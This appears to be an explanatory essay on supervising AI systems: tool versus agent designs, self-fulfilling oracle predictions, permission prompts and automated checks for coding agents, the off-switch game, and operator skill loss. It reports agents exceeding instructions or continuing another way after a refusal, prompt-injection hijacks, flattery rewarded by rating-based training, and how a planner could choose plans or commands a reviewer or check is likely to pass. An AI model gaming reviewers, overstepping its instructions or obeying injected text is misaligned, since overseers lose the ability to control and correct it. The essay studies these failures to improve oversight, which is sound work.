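A language model that has only learned to predict text doesn't score plans by the effect of adopting them or by the effect of displaying them. But companies usually go on to train their chatbots partly on people's ratings of the answers. This rewards whatever people like once they have read it, which is closer to scoring a plan by the effect of displaying it. This can matter even if a chatbot doesn't work out in advance how to influence anyone, because the training may have left it with habits, such as flattery, that earned high ratings.

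Some proposals would avoid building useful AI as a single agent with broad aims. Under one, known as comprehensive AI services, general intelligence would be a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job. A translation service, for example, could be better than any human translator without planning anything beyond the text. This is plausible for translation, but the approach is less reassuring for a service that manages companies, because that job involves choosing actions towards an end over many steps, however narrowly it is described.

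Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, proposed a "Scientist AI" with colleagues in 2025. One part would generate theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with explicit estimates of uncertainty. Its developers would train it to explain the world rather than to please or imitate people, which would avoid the problem with ratings. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

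The proposal would also use the system as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The second premise no longer applies here, because an agent chooses the actions and a machine decides which ones to block. Safety then depends on how accurate the estimates are and whether the agent can find harmful actions that the guardrail misjudges. A person might set the acceptable level of risk but see none of the individual decisions.

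### Cyborgism and the claim that only the human steers

Cyborgism, by contrast, leaves far more decisions to the person. Its supporters want to keep a language model as a predictor of text, without the further training that makes it behave like an assistant. Such a model is hard to keep on one subject, but supporters see this as an advantage because the model has no goal of its own for the conversation, so the person can direct it.

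Some researchers use an interface called Loom, which displays several possible continuations of a text as branches of a tree. The researcher picks one, edits it or returns to an earlier branch, and the model continues from there. Over time the researcher learns which kinds of text lead to which continuations.

A rough calculation shows how this differs from approving a finished plan. If a planner compares a billion plans and displays eight, it has done the equivalent of halving the options 27 times, and the person who picks one of the eight adds three more halvings. A researcher who chooses among eight continuations at each of 50 points has done the equivalent of 150 halvings. The researcher can also abandon a line of thought early, which someone looking at a finished plan can't do.

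But unless the researcher writes something themselves, they can choose only from what the model has written. If all eight continuations of an argument rest on the same false premise, choosing carefully among them won't remove it. Soon after the proposal appeared in 2023, readers raised this kind of objection. One agreed that the person steers in an important sense, but thought the unqualified claim was false because the model also shapes the direction within every passage. The values and characters it has absorbed from human writing affect what it produces. Another argued that nobody knows how to tell whether a person remains in control of a partnership like this.

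Supporters replied that a clear interface helps. Seeing several continuations side by side, for example, reminds people that the model could have written many other things, which makes any one continuation less compelling. Supporters also accepted that long sessions can be absorbing and disturbing, and recommended the practice only for psychologically resilient people. The evidence that the practice improves research comes mostly from personal accounts, so it is still hard to say how much people steer the model or how good the results are.

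The proposal's supporters worry that, if it works, records of skilled people steering models would provide good training data for models that steer themselves, just as a teleoperator's commands can train a robot. They also concede that it is hard to make an AI system more useful without making it more like an agent.

### Advice that changes what people do

A system can influence events through its advice even when it has no preferences about them. One comment on Karnofsky's essay describes an oracle that always gives the prediction most likely to be correct. If the oracle can also anticipate how people will react to a prediction, it may give one that comes true because people act on it.

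Suppose someone asks an oracle AI whether a bank will survive the year. If the oracle gives no answer, the bank has a 97% chance of surviving. If it predicts survival, a few nervous customers leave, and the prediction has a 90% chance of being right. If it predicts failure, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the prediction has a 95% chance of being right. An oracle programmed only to choose the prediction most likely to be right will predict failure, which will probably cause a sound bank to fail.

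Another commenter replied that scoring each question separately would give an oracle no reason to influence later questions. This would not protect the bank, because the answer to a single question causes the harm. A better remedy is to score the oracle on predictions that nobody reads. It would then estimate the bank's chances without any announcement, and predict survival. Publishing that prediction would make it slightly wrong, since the bank's chance of survival would fall from 97% to 90%, but the oracle would have no incentive to cause a panic.

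One commenter on *Tools versus agents* proposed a more drastic limit, a system that only proves mathematical theorems. It would receive a set of axioms and a statement to prove or disprove, and its score would be 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of computing steps it took to reach a correct answer. After each problem, its operators would restore it to its original state. The system would be an optimiser by any definition, and perhaps a very powerful one, but it would contain no information about people and could not accumulate any from one problem to the next.

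Another commenter replied that such a system would have limited uses until it was given knowledge of physics, and could become very dangerous if it was given detailed knowledge of the earth and of people. The system is safe because of what it doesn't know and can't reach, and the same limits would protect people from an agent. The AI advisers that companies sell, by contrast, have read an enormous amount about people and talk to them all day.

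Bad advice is much more dangerous when a system has selected it for its effect on the reader. Suppose a reviewer recognises 95 of every 100 harmful plans. If harmful plans arise by accident, the reviewer misses five in 100. But if a planner drafts 100 versions of a harmful plan and shows the reviewer the one they are most likely to accept, the reviewer will usually miss it. The reviewer is as skilled as before, but the 95% success rate is no longer a good measure of the risk. Adding a second reviewer who tends to miss different plans would help against accidental harm, but might help less against selected plans if the planner could predict both reviewers.

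People can also defer to a system that doesn't select its advice in this way. The employee who wanted a resignation letter, for example, may have followed a suggestion that was just the most common one in similar text. Such a system's mistakes are easier to find because they aren't concentrated where this particular reader is least likely to look. But if millions of people consult the same model, they may all receive the same mistaken advice.

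### Which losses of control the argument covers

The argument is strongest for active loss of control, and for a tool that can only display results, scores plans without regard to how people will react to them, and runs in a closed system. Such a tool has no way to copy itself or disable its off-switch, and it does not select plans to get a person to do either for it. But it can still misjudge a plan that a person then carries out.

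Most current chatbots meet these conditions only in part. They act mainly through text, but their training rewards responses that people approve of, and many can search the web or run code. A person who reads their advice critically has more control than one who reviews an agent's actions afterward, but how much more depends on whether the person can recognize advice they should reject.

The argument is weaker for complicated plans. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay observed that following driving directions is probably fine, but that someone who follows a long and important plan without understanding it could do enormous harm one innocent-looking step at a time. That person selects every action in the sense of the second premise, but the reasons for the choices are all in the machine. If the plan includes setting up new systems that run by themselves, people could lose control in the active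 sense even though the tool never acted.

The argument does not cover the passive form. A tool that gives excellent advice may even make that form more likely, since people have less reason to keep up the knowledge they would need to disagree with the tool.

In 2025, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face made a more limited recommendation that did not depend on any claim about goals. They argued that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, which can write and run their own code without human limits, because the risks to people grow as people give up more control. Their recommendation permits many designs that Karnofsky would not have called tools, such as an agent that needs approval for certain actions. It is also easier to apply than a rule about goals, because an inspector can check a system's permissions more readily than what it is optimising.

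Neither rule protects anyone from an agent that somebody else has released. An organisation that uses only tools might get useful advice on stopping the agent, but would still have to defend its computers against it like everyone else. This is why Karnofsky treated the people who launch unsafe agents as a security problem.

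## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

A veto over an agent's actions, like the argument for tools, depends on a person being able to recognise a harmful proposal. Coding agents are useful for testing this ability because they ask for permission so often that researchers can count people's answers.

### What a permission prompt shows

A language model can delete a folder only by writing a command for the software around it to run. Software that requires permission holds the command, shows it to the user and runs it only if the user approves. If the user refuses, the software reports the refusal to the model, which continues from there. Many products also let the user give a broader approval that covers the rest of the session.

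Refusing an action blocks that action but may not limit what the agent does next. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, describes an interviewee who refused several requests, only for the agent to carry on another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still working within the limit they had tried to set.

Approval prompts are most useful when the user knows something the agent doesn't. Anthropic's March 2026 report on its coding agent, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a project). The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. With a prompt, the user could quickly say which they meant, so the agent wouldn't have to guess.

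But some dangers don't appear in the approval prompt. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a routine command that clears out old build files and then rebuilds a program. Another file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one project it removes only the build files, and in another it also removes the source code and its entire history, but the prompt looks the same in both.

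*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (Some reports fell into both groups.)

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine does better to ask a person before acting. In the game, a robot's only aim is to do what is best for a person. It is considering an action worth *U* to that person, but it doesn't know *U*. The robot can act at once, which yields *U*; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

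If the person is perfectly rational, they allow the action whenever *U* is at least 0. Waiting is then never the worse choice, because a veto would mean that the action was harmful. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way, though its advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

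where E is the average over the robot's beliefs about *U*, and π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*.

The value of a veto therefore depends on how π changes with *U*. If the person allows the same share of actions regardless of their worth, waiting for approval gives a result between acting and switching off, so it can't beat the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this kind of veto to a lightning strike. They also say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red off switch.

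To represent adults who sometimes make mistakes, they assume that errors become rarer as more is at stake. In their formula, the person approves an action worth *U* with probability π(*U*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means a less reliable person. If β is 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −20 about twice in a billion times. The formula describes someone who considers every request and misjudges a few close calls reasonably well, but it poorly describes someone who has stopped reading and approves a disaster as readily as anything else. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

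The game lasts a single round, so the person never gets tired of answering. Today's coding agents ask because the software around them forces them to, not because of this calculation. But the same calculation gives the value of a reviewer.

### What a veto is worth

Suppose each action that an agent proposes has a 0.9 chance of gaining 1 and a 0.1 chance of losing 20. The reviewer never blocks a good action, and catches a share *c* of the bad ones. The average value of a proposed action is

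0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 × (1 − *c*) = −1.1 + 2*c*

Not running the agent has a value of 0. The table includes the catch rates Anthropic measured for people (13.6%) and for an automated check (89%).

| Share of bad actions caught | Average value per proposed action |
|---|---|
| 0% (no review) | −1.10 |
| 13.6% | −0.83 |
| 55% | 0 |
| 89% | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.90 |

The agent is worth running only if the reviewer catches more than 55% of its bad actions. A reviewer who catches 13.6% reduces the damage, but a company that runs the agent only because someone is approving its actions still ends up worse off than if it had not run it.

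The result changes if bad actions are rare. If one in 100 is bad, and a good action gains 1, the agent gains an average of 0.79 per action without review. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad actions adds less than 0.03, so that reviewer is worth having only if the burden of answering a prompt is less than about 3% of the gain from a good action. A reviewer who catches 89% adds 0.18.

### A test of 1,053 reviewers

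In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people review commands, as it made automatic checking the default for many of its users. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

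The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only six that the testers refused.

By these numbers, the testers would have added little to the check. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, and 110 would have got past both. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

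The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many permission requests. But fatigue during the session accounts for few of the failures. If the testers had caught 17% throughout, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, and still approved more than 870. Anthropic also doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster.

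The comparison calls for caution. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers had no stake in the code, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more closely. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused in this experiment, and a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that even the better result leaves 11% of the dangerous commands unblocked.

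Records of ordinary use suggest that users, like paid testers, can be inattentive, though these records are harder to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Users would be right to approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine, and Anthropic accepts that most probably are. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different way of doing the work, rather than because they have spotted a danger. Still, the gap between the two rates suggests that people form opinions about plans more readily than about commands.

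Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

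This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised them in March not to substitute auto mode for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. Developers who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work with manual approval, which could produce a gap like this even if the two methods were equally good. The grading model could also have made mistakes. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in all sessions.

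### Why other reviewers did better or worse

No independent team appears to have repeated the tester experiment, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a related one with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

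The task was easier in several ways. The prompts described each action in plain language, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions were bad, so participants had frequent reminders that the assistant could overstep. Some of the bad actions were fairly harmless. Among people who approved everything individually, 88% allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed it to post publicly that the user was travelling. These choices are closer to those of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' noisy but rational person than to the click-through approvals in Anthropic's study.

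Even this performance would barely be enough in the invented case. Yan's participants also let through only 94.1% of necessary actions. A reviewer with both rates would make the agent worth about 0.04 per action.

People can do much worse when the agent itself misleads them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, for example through a hidden note in a job applicant's CV. Only 8.6% of those who had seen a one-time warning noticed anything odd, compared with 20% of those who had a constant reminder on screen and 25% of those who got an alert that interrupted their work. These differences are approximate because the paper reports the group sizes inconsistently. People with technical expertise did slightly worse than the others. The study did not involve permission prompts, but a user who trusts an agent's account of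 its work will probably also trust the actions it proposes.

Supervision helped more in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which tested web pages designed to manipulate visitors. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. They often ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling down to read the full terms and conditions. This cautious strategy works even if the person doesn't correctly identify the problem. However, eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

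### An automated check in place of the person

Auto mode replaces the human reviewer with another model. According to Anthropic's March report, some actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, go ahead without a check. For most others, including most commands, a quick filter makes a yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, the reviewing model assesses the action again at greater length. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. After a refusal, the agent looks for another approach, and a person takes over after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

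Anthropic tested this version on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent exceeded its instructions while trying to help. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Overeager actions are therefore probably harder to catch than the clearly dangerous commands in the August experiment, though Anthropic also improved the check in between.

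The quick filter alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The better version depends on how common bad actions are. In the invented case, where one action in ten is bad, the filter alone would yield 0.69 per action and the full check 0.56. If one in 100 were bad, the filter alone would yield 0.89 and the full check 0.95.

Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action. In August it still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment doesn't contradict this advice, because it measured how people usually review actions, not how well they can review them.

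The check did far worse in an independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on 128 requests written so that the purpose was clear but the exact target or acceptable risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because the agent often edited files inside the project, which the check doesn't examine. Among the 160 actions it did examine, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say that their requests differ too much from ordinary use for the result to contradict Anthropic's figures. The result does show that a catch rate of 89% on one set of commands may not hold for others.

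Wu and colleagues compared several automated approvers on 682 coding tasks. The agent caused harm in 19.7% of the tasks with no approver and in 14.8% with auto mode. Neither the agent nor the check used Anthropic's models, so the comparison tests auto mode's design more than the product. Auto mode helped little in another 102 tasks, where the harm was hidden in a program the user had asked the agent to run. The agent caused harm in 62.7% of these with auto mode and in 71.6% with no approver.

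Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed environment and lists what it changed, which files it read and what it tried to send. A model then decides whether to keep the result or restore the previous state. Harm fell to 6.7% in the first set of tasks and 7.8% in the second. Each task in the second set had a harmless version with the same request and the same command. A model that saw only the conversation blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, while the same model with the list of effects blocked 1%. Without the list, the model had to guess, because the conversation did not show which program was safe. People who read only the command also lack this information, although Wu and colleagues did not test human reviewers.

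Caper has limits too. Restoring the environment can't bring back data that has already left it, so Wu and colleagues cut off the environment's internet access. A program could also behave well during the trial run and cause harm later.

These studies deal mostly with mistakes, whereas a loss of control would probably involve an agent that tries to get past the check. Apollo Research, a British company, came closest to testing this by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. According to Anthropic, the check missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after it was strengthened. An agent with harmful aims might get past the check more often than these prepared attacks did by choosing commands the check is likely to approve, as a planner could choose plans a human reviewer is likely to approve. In March the check was itself a Claude model, so it may share some of the agent's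 blind spots.

In another set of attacks, the company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through hidden instructions, and none succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks turned off. The models themselves were resisting almost all of the attacks, so the result is limited evidence that the check works.

### How many approvals, when, and about what

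The fall from 17% to 5% is a reason to show people fewer prompts in long sessions. In short sessions, fewer prompts may not make people more careful. In Yan's experiment, a model automatically approved eight of the necessary actions for one group, so that group answered 10 prompts instead of 18. They blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by people who saw every prompt. They spent 120 seconds answering prompts instead of 142.

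Asking a person to approve fewer actions is safe only if the person is still asked about the ones that need review. In Yan's experiment, the model passed all seven excessive actions on to the person, but in Ji and colleagues' tests, auto mode would have let most such actions through without anyone seeing them.

A third group set general rules in advance and mostly chose "ask", the apparently cautious option. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Repeated approval also doesn't prove that a user has come to trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so software that learns from these answers could wrongly treat them as a sign of trust.

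Approval should come before any action that is hard to reverse, as Shavit and colleagues advised. Wu and colleagues also tested a system that let commands run and then showed the agent what had changed, so that it could reverse any damage. With this system, 35.3% of the tasks with hidden harm still ended badly, compared with 7.8% under Caper. In the larger set, it left slightly more harm than no approval at all, because an agent can't take back a password it has sent. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and a chance to undo the action afterwards.

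People can also control an agent before it acts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers set limits in advance and work out goals with the agent. They can probably contribute most at this stage, because they know what they want and can judge whether a written plan matches it. The 39% rejection rate for plans fits this explanation.

But a plan can't list the effects of every command, and steps that look acceptable separately can together do something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes this problem and recommends that a request for approval show what the action would complete. Suppose a user forbids an agent to publish a customer list. The agent copies the list into a documentation folder and later publishes the folder. The user might approve each step if the prompt described only that step.

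*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats previewing a plan, confirming a risky step and interrupting the agent as separate safeguards. On present evidence, it would make sense for a person to approve the plan and for software to screen individual commands by their effects. The person would decide again only when an action would spend money, send information outside or delete something permanently. The administrator with the nearly full storage would then answer one question about a folder of signed contracts instead of 4,000 about separate files.

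People asked to approve an agent's action might still make the wrong decision. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people reviewed an agent's code that contained hidden faults, and some failed to recognise a fault even after seeing evidence that revealed it. In four of 30 cases where they did recognise a fault, they failed to fix it.

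## Supervising a system that seldom fails

Someone who approves an agent's commands has to respond to each one, but someone who only watches and steps in when something goes wrong may have nothing to do for hours. Pilots and chemical plant operators were in this position long before AI agents existed, and in 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the job is hard to do well.

### Bainbridge's ironies

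*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) starts with an engineer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to remove them from the plant by automating as much as he can. The operator is left with the tasks the engineer couldn't work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

Taking over requires practice, which the operator no longer gets. Experienced operators can bring a process to a new output level quickly and with few adjustments, while beginners make the output swing back and forth. An operator who has spent years watching a machine make the adjustments may perform like a beginner. Operators also usually have to take over because something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

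Operators' knowledge also fades when they seldom use it. They learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her time were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire the same skills.

Monitoring a system that seldom fails is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happened. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

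Companies automate decisions because a machine makes them faster or better than an operator, so even a fully attentive operator can't check each one as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

### Four ways to miss a bad payment

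Suppose a company's AI agent pays 200 invoices a day while a clerk watches. If one payment in 2,000 would go to a fraudster, a fraudulent payment comes up about every ten working days. The clerk could fail to stop it for four reasons.

One problem is that the supervisor stops paying attention. The clerk is reading email, or is looking at the screen but thinking about something else, when a supplier's bank details change. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes both lapses in people who supervise cars. They use their phones, and their minds wander because the task is monotonous. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the backup driver was watching television on her phone, according to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*.

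Automation bias leads the clerk to accept the payment because the agent has marked it "verified", even after seeing that the new account is in another country. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* gives more dramatic examples, such as drivers who followed their navigation systems into rivers and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency.

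A clerk who has lost situation awareness notices that something is wrong but doesn't know enough to respond. They may not know whether the agent has already paid this supplier, or which payments the bank can still recall. Regaining awareness takes time. Bainbridge mentions that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

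Finally, after two years of watching the agent, the clerk may have lost the ability to recognise a forged invoice.

Lapses in attention and loss of skill need different remedies. A loud alarm will get the attention of a clerk who is reading email, but it won't help one who can't recognise a forgery. Attention can fail within half an hour, while a well-practised skill probably takes months or years to fade.

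### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

An experiment at Volvo shows that keeping a supervisor's eyes on the road may not be enough. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a car that seemed to drive itself around a test track, although a safety driver in the back seat was in control. According to *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), the researchers told participants that the system had limitations, that objects in the lane might require them to intervene, and that they could steer or brake at any time. Participants who looked away too often or for too long received reminders.

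The test car followed another vehicle for half an hour at up to 70 km/h. Then the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary inflatable car or a bag of rubbish, about 60 metres and three seconds ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road. Requiring 30 of the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded. Drivers hit the inflatable car and the bag at similar rates, so the result isn't only because some thought a bag was harmless to hit.

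Automation bias explains much of this. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them it might not. Inattention also contributed, since 70% of them had paid relatively little attention to the road during the previous half hour.

Only drivers who reported high trust in the system crashed. But all the drivers rated their trust after the event, when those who had just swerved around the object had an obvious reason to report low trust. All 76 drivers used the automation, so the study doesn't show how many would have hit the object while driving themselves.

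### More automation, worse recovery

If automation leaves people less able to take over, more automation should make the problem worse. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues tested this with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a machine as more automated if it did more of the work within one of the four stages described by Parasuraman and colleagues, or if it also took on later stages.

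More automation went with better performance while the machine worked (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29).

The effect was much stronger in experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing or recommending an action. In those experiments, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although the published figures imply that only two experiments contributed to it. If the result holds up, it supports designs that show people the situation and let them decide what to do. It is less encouraging for tool AI as Karnofsky defined it, because his tool recommends an action.

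Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students, and the results varied a lot. Only nine experiments measured how people performed after a breakdown, and not all of them found a decline. Jamieson and Skraaning think the selection of experiments for the meta-analysis was reasonable, but their doubts about predictions for complex workplaces apply here too.

### When a person makes the AI's answers worse

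Supervisors can also do harm by stepping in when they shouldn't. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (Hedges' *g*), but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision.

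The result depended on who was better at the task. If the person was better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but if the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (*g* = −0.54). In one pair of experiments, people from the same participant pool used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for two different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
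| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who judged hotel reviews would have scored 73% by always accepting the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI, which would explain the results for birds.

Newer AI doesn't seem to have solved this problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this is only a correlation. AI agents searched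 for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the figures may contain undetected errors.

Both meta-analyses measure average performance, but a safety supervisor is there to prevent rare, serious failures and can be worth having even if they lower the average. Suppose one payment in 2,000 is fraudulent, and the clerk stops half of the fraudulent payments but also wrongly stops 1% of the sound ones. The clerk then raises about 40 false alarms for each fraud prevented. This is worthwhile if a fraud costs €50,000 and a false alarm takes only a phone call to resolve.

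If the agent became ten times more reliable and the clerk's error rates stayed the same, there would be 400 false alarms for each fraud. The clerk's managers would probably ask why so many suppliers were complaining, and the clerk would learn to stop fewer payments.

### Skill loss among doctors

There is little direct evidence that professionals lose skill by working with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four centres in Poland during the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find polyps.

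The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers did not assign procedures at random, and patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas.

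Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may have got used to the software pointing things out, and looked less carefully when it was off. That would be a problem of attention, and perhaps easier to reverse. The patients' results would be the same in either case, but the hospital would need to know the cause to choose between retraining its doctors and changing when they use the AI.

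### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. (Mitchell also co-wrote the 2025 recommendation against fully autonomous agents.) They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the more people rely on agents, the more they lose the attention, judgement and expertise needed to supervise them. They blame current designs, which require users to pursue their own goals and guard against harm at the same time, while the agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them.

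They also describe a feedback loop in models trained on people's reactions. A tired user is likely to approve a plan quickly if the explanation is fluent. If the developer counts this approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next user less likely to look closely. Like the flattery that training on ratings can encourage, this can happen without anyone intending it.

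Evidence supports some parts of this. People over-rely on AI, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred models that flattered them. The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which fits the claim about fatigue. Other evidence is weaker, such as early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, and complaints users posted online.

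The complete loop is still a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". Researchers could test it by training one model on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from tired ones, then counting the faults new reviewers miss in each model's work. The slogan also goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because much of the research on declining skills is about people, such as students, who use AI to do a task, rather than people who watch an agent do it. With a coding agent, though, using AI and watching it work are hard to separate.

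Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must follow as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These differences make adapting harder, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt. Some developers already set limits for agents in advance instead of watching every step.

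Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong or lead users to settle on an opinion too early, and that no interface helps a reviewer who is exhausted or unqualified. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but were associated with larger improvements over people working alone in the 2026 one.

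The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such a system, and that training on users' preferences can't produce one if those users are too tired to judge. The second point is weaker when developers can check results directly, for example by running hidden tests on an agent's code, but many tasks have no such test.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

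Mitchell and colleagues list about twenty remedies and recommend using several together. They drew the list from research on automation and human-computer interaction but did not themselves test the remedies.

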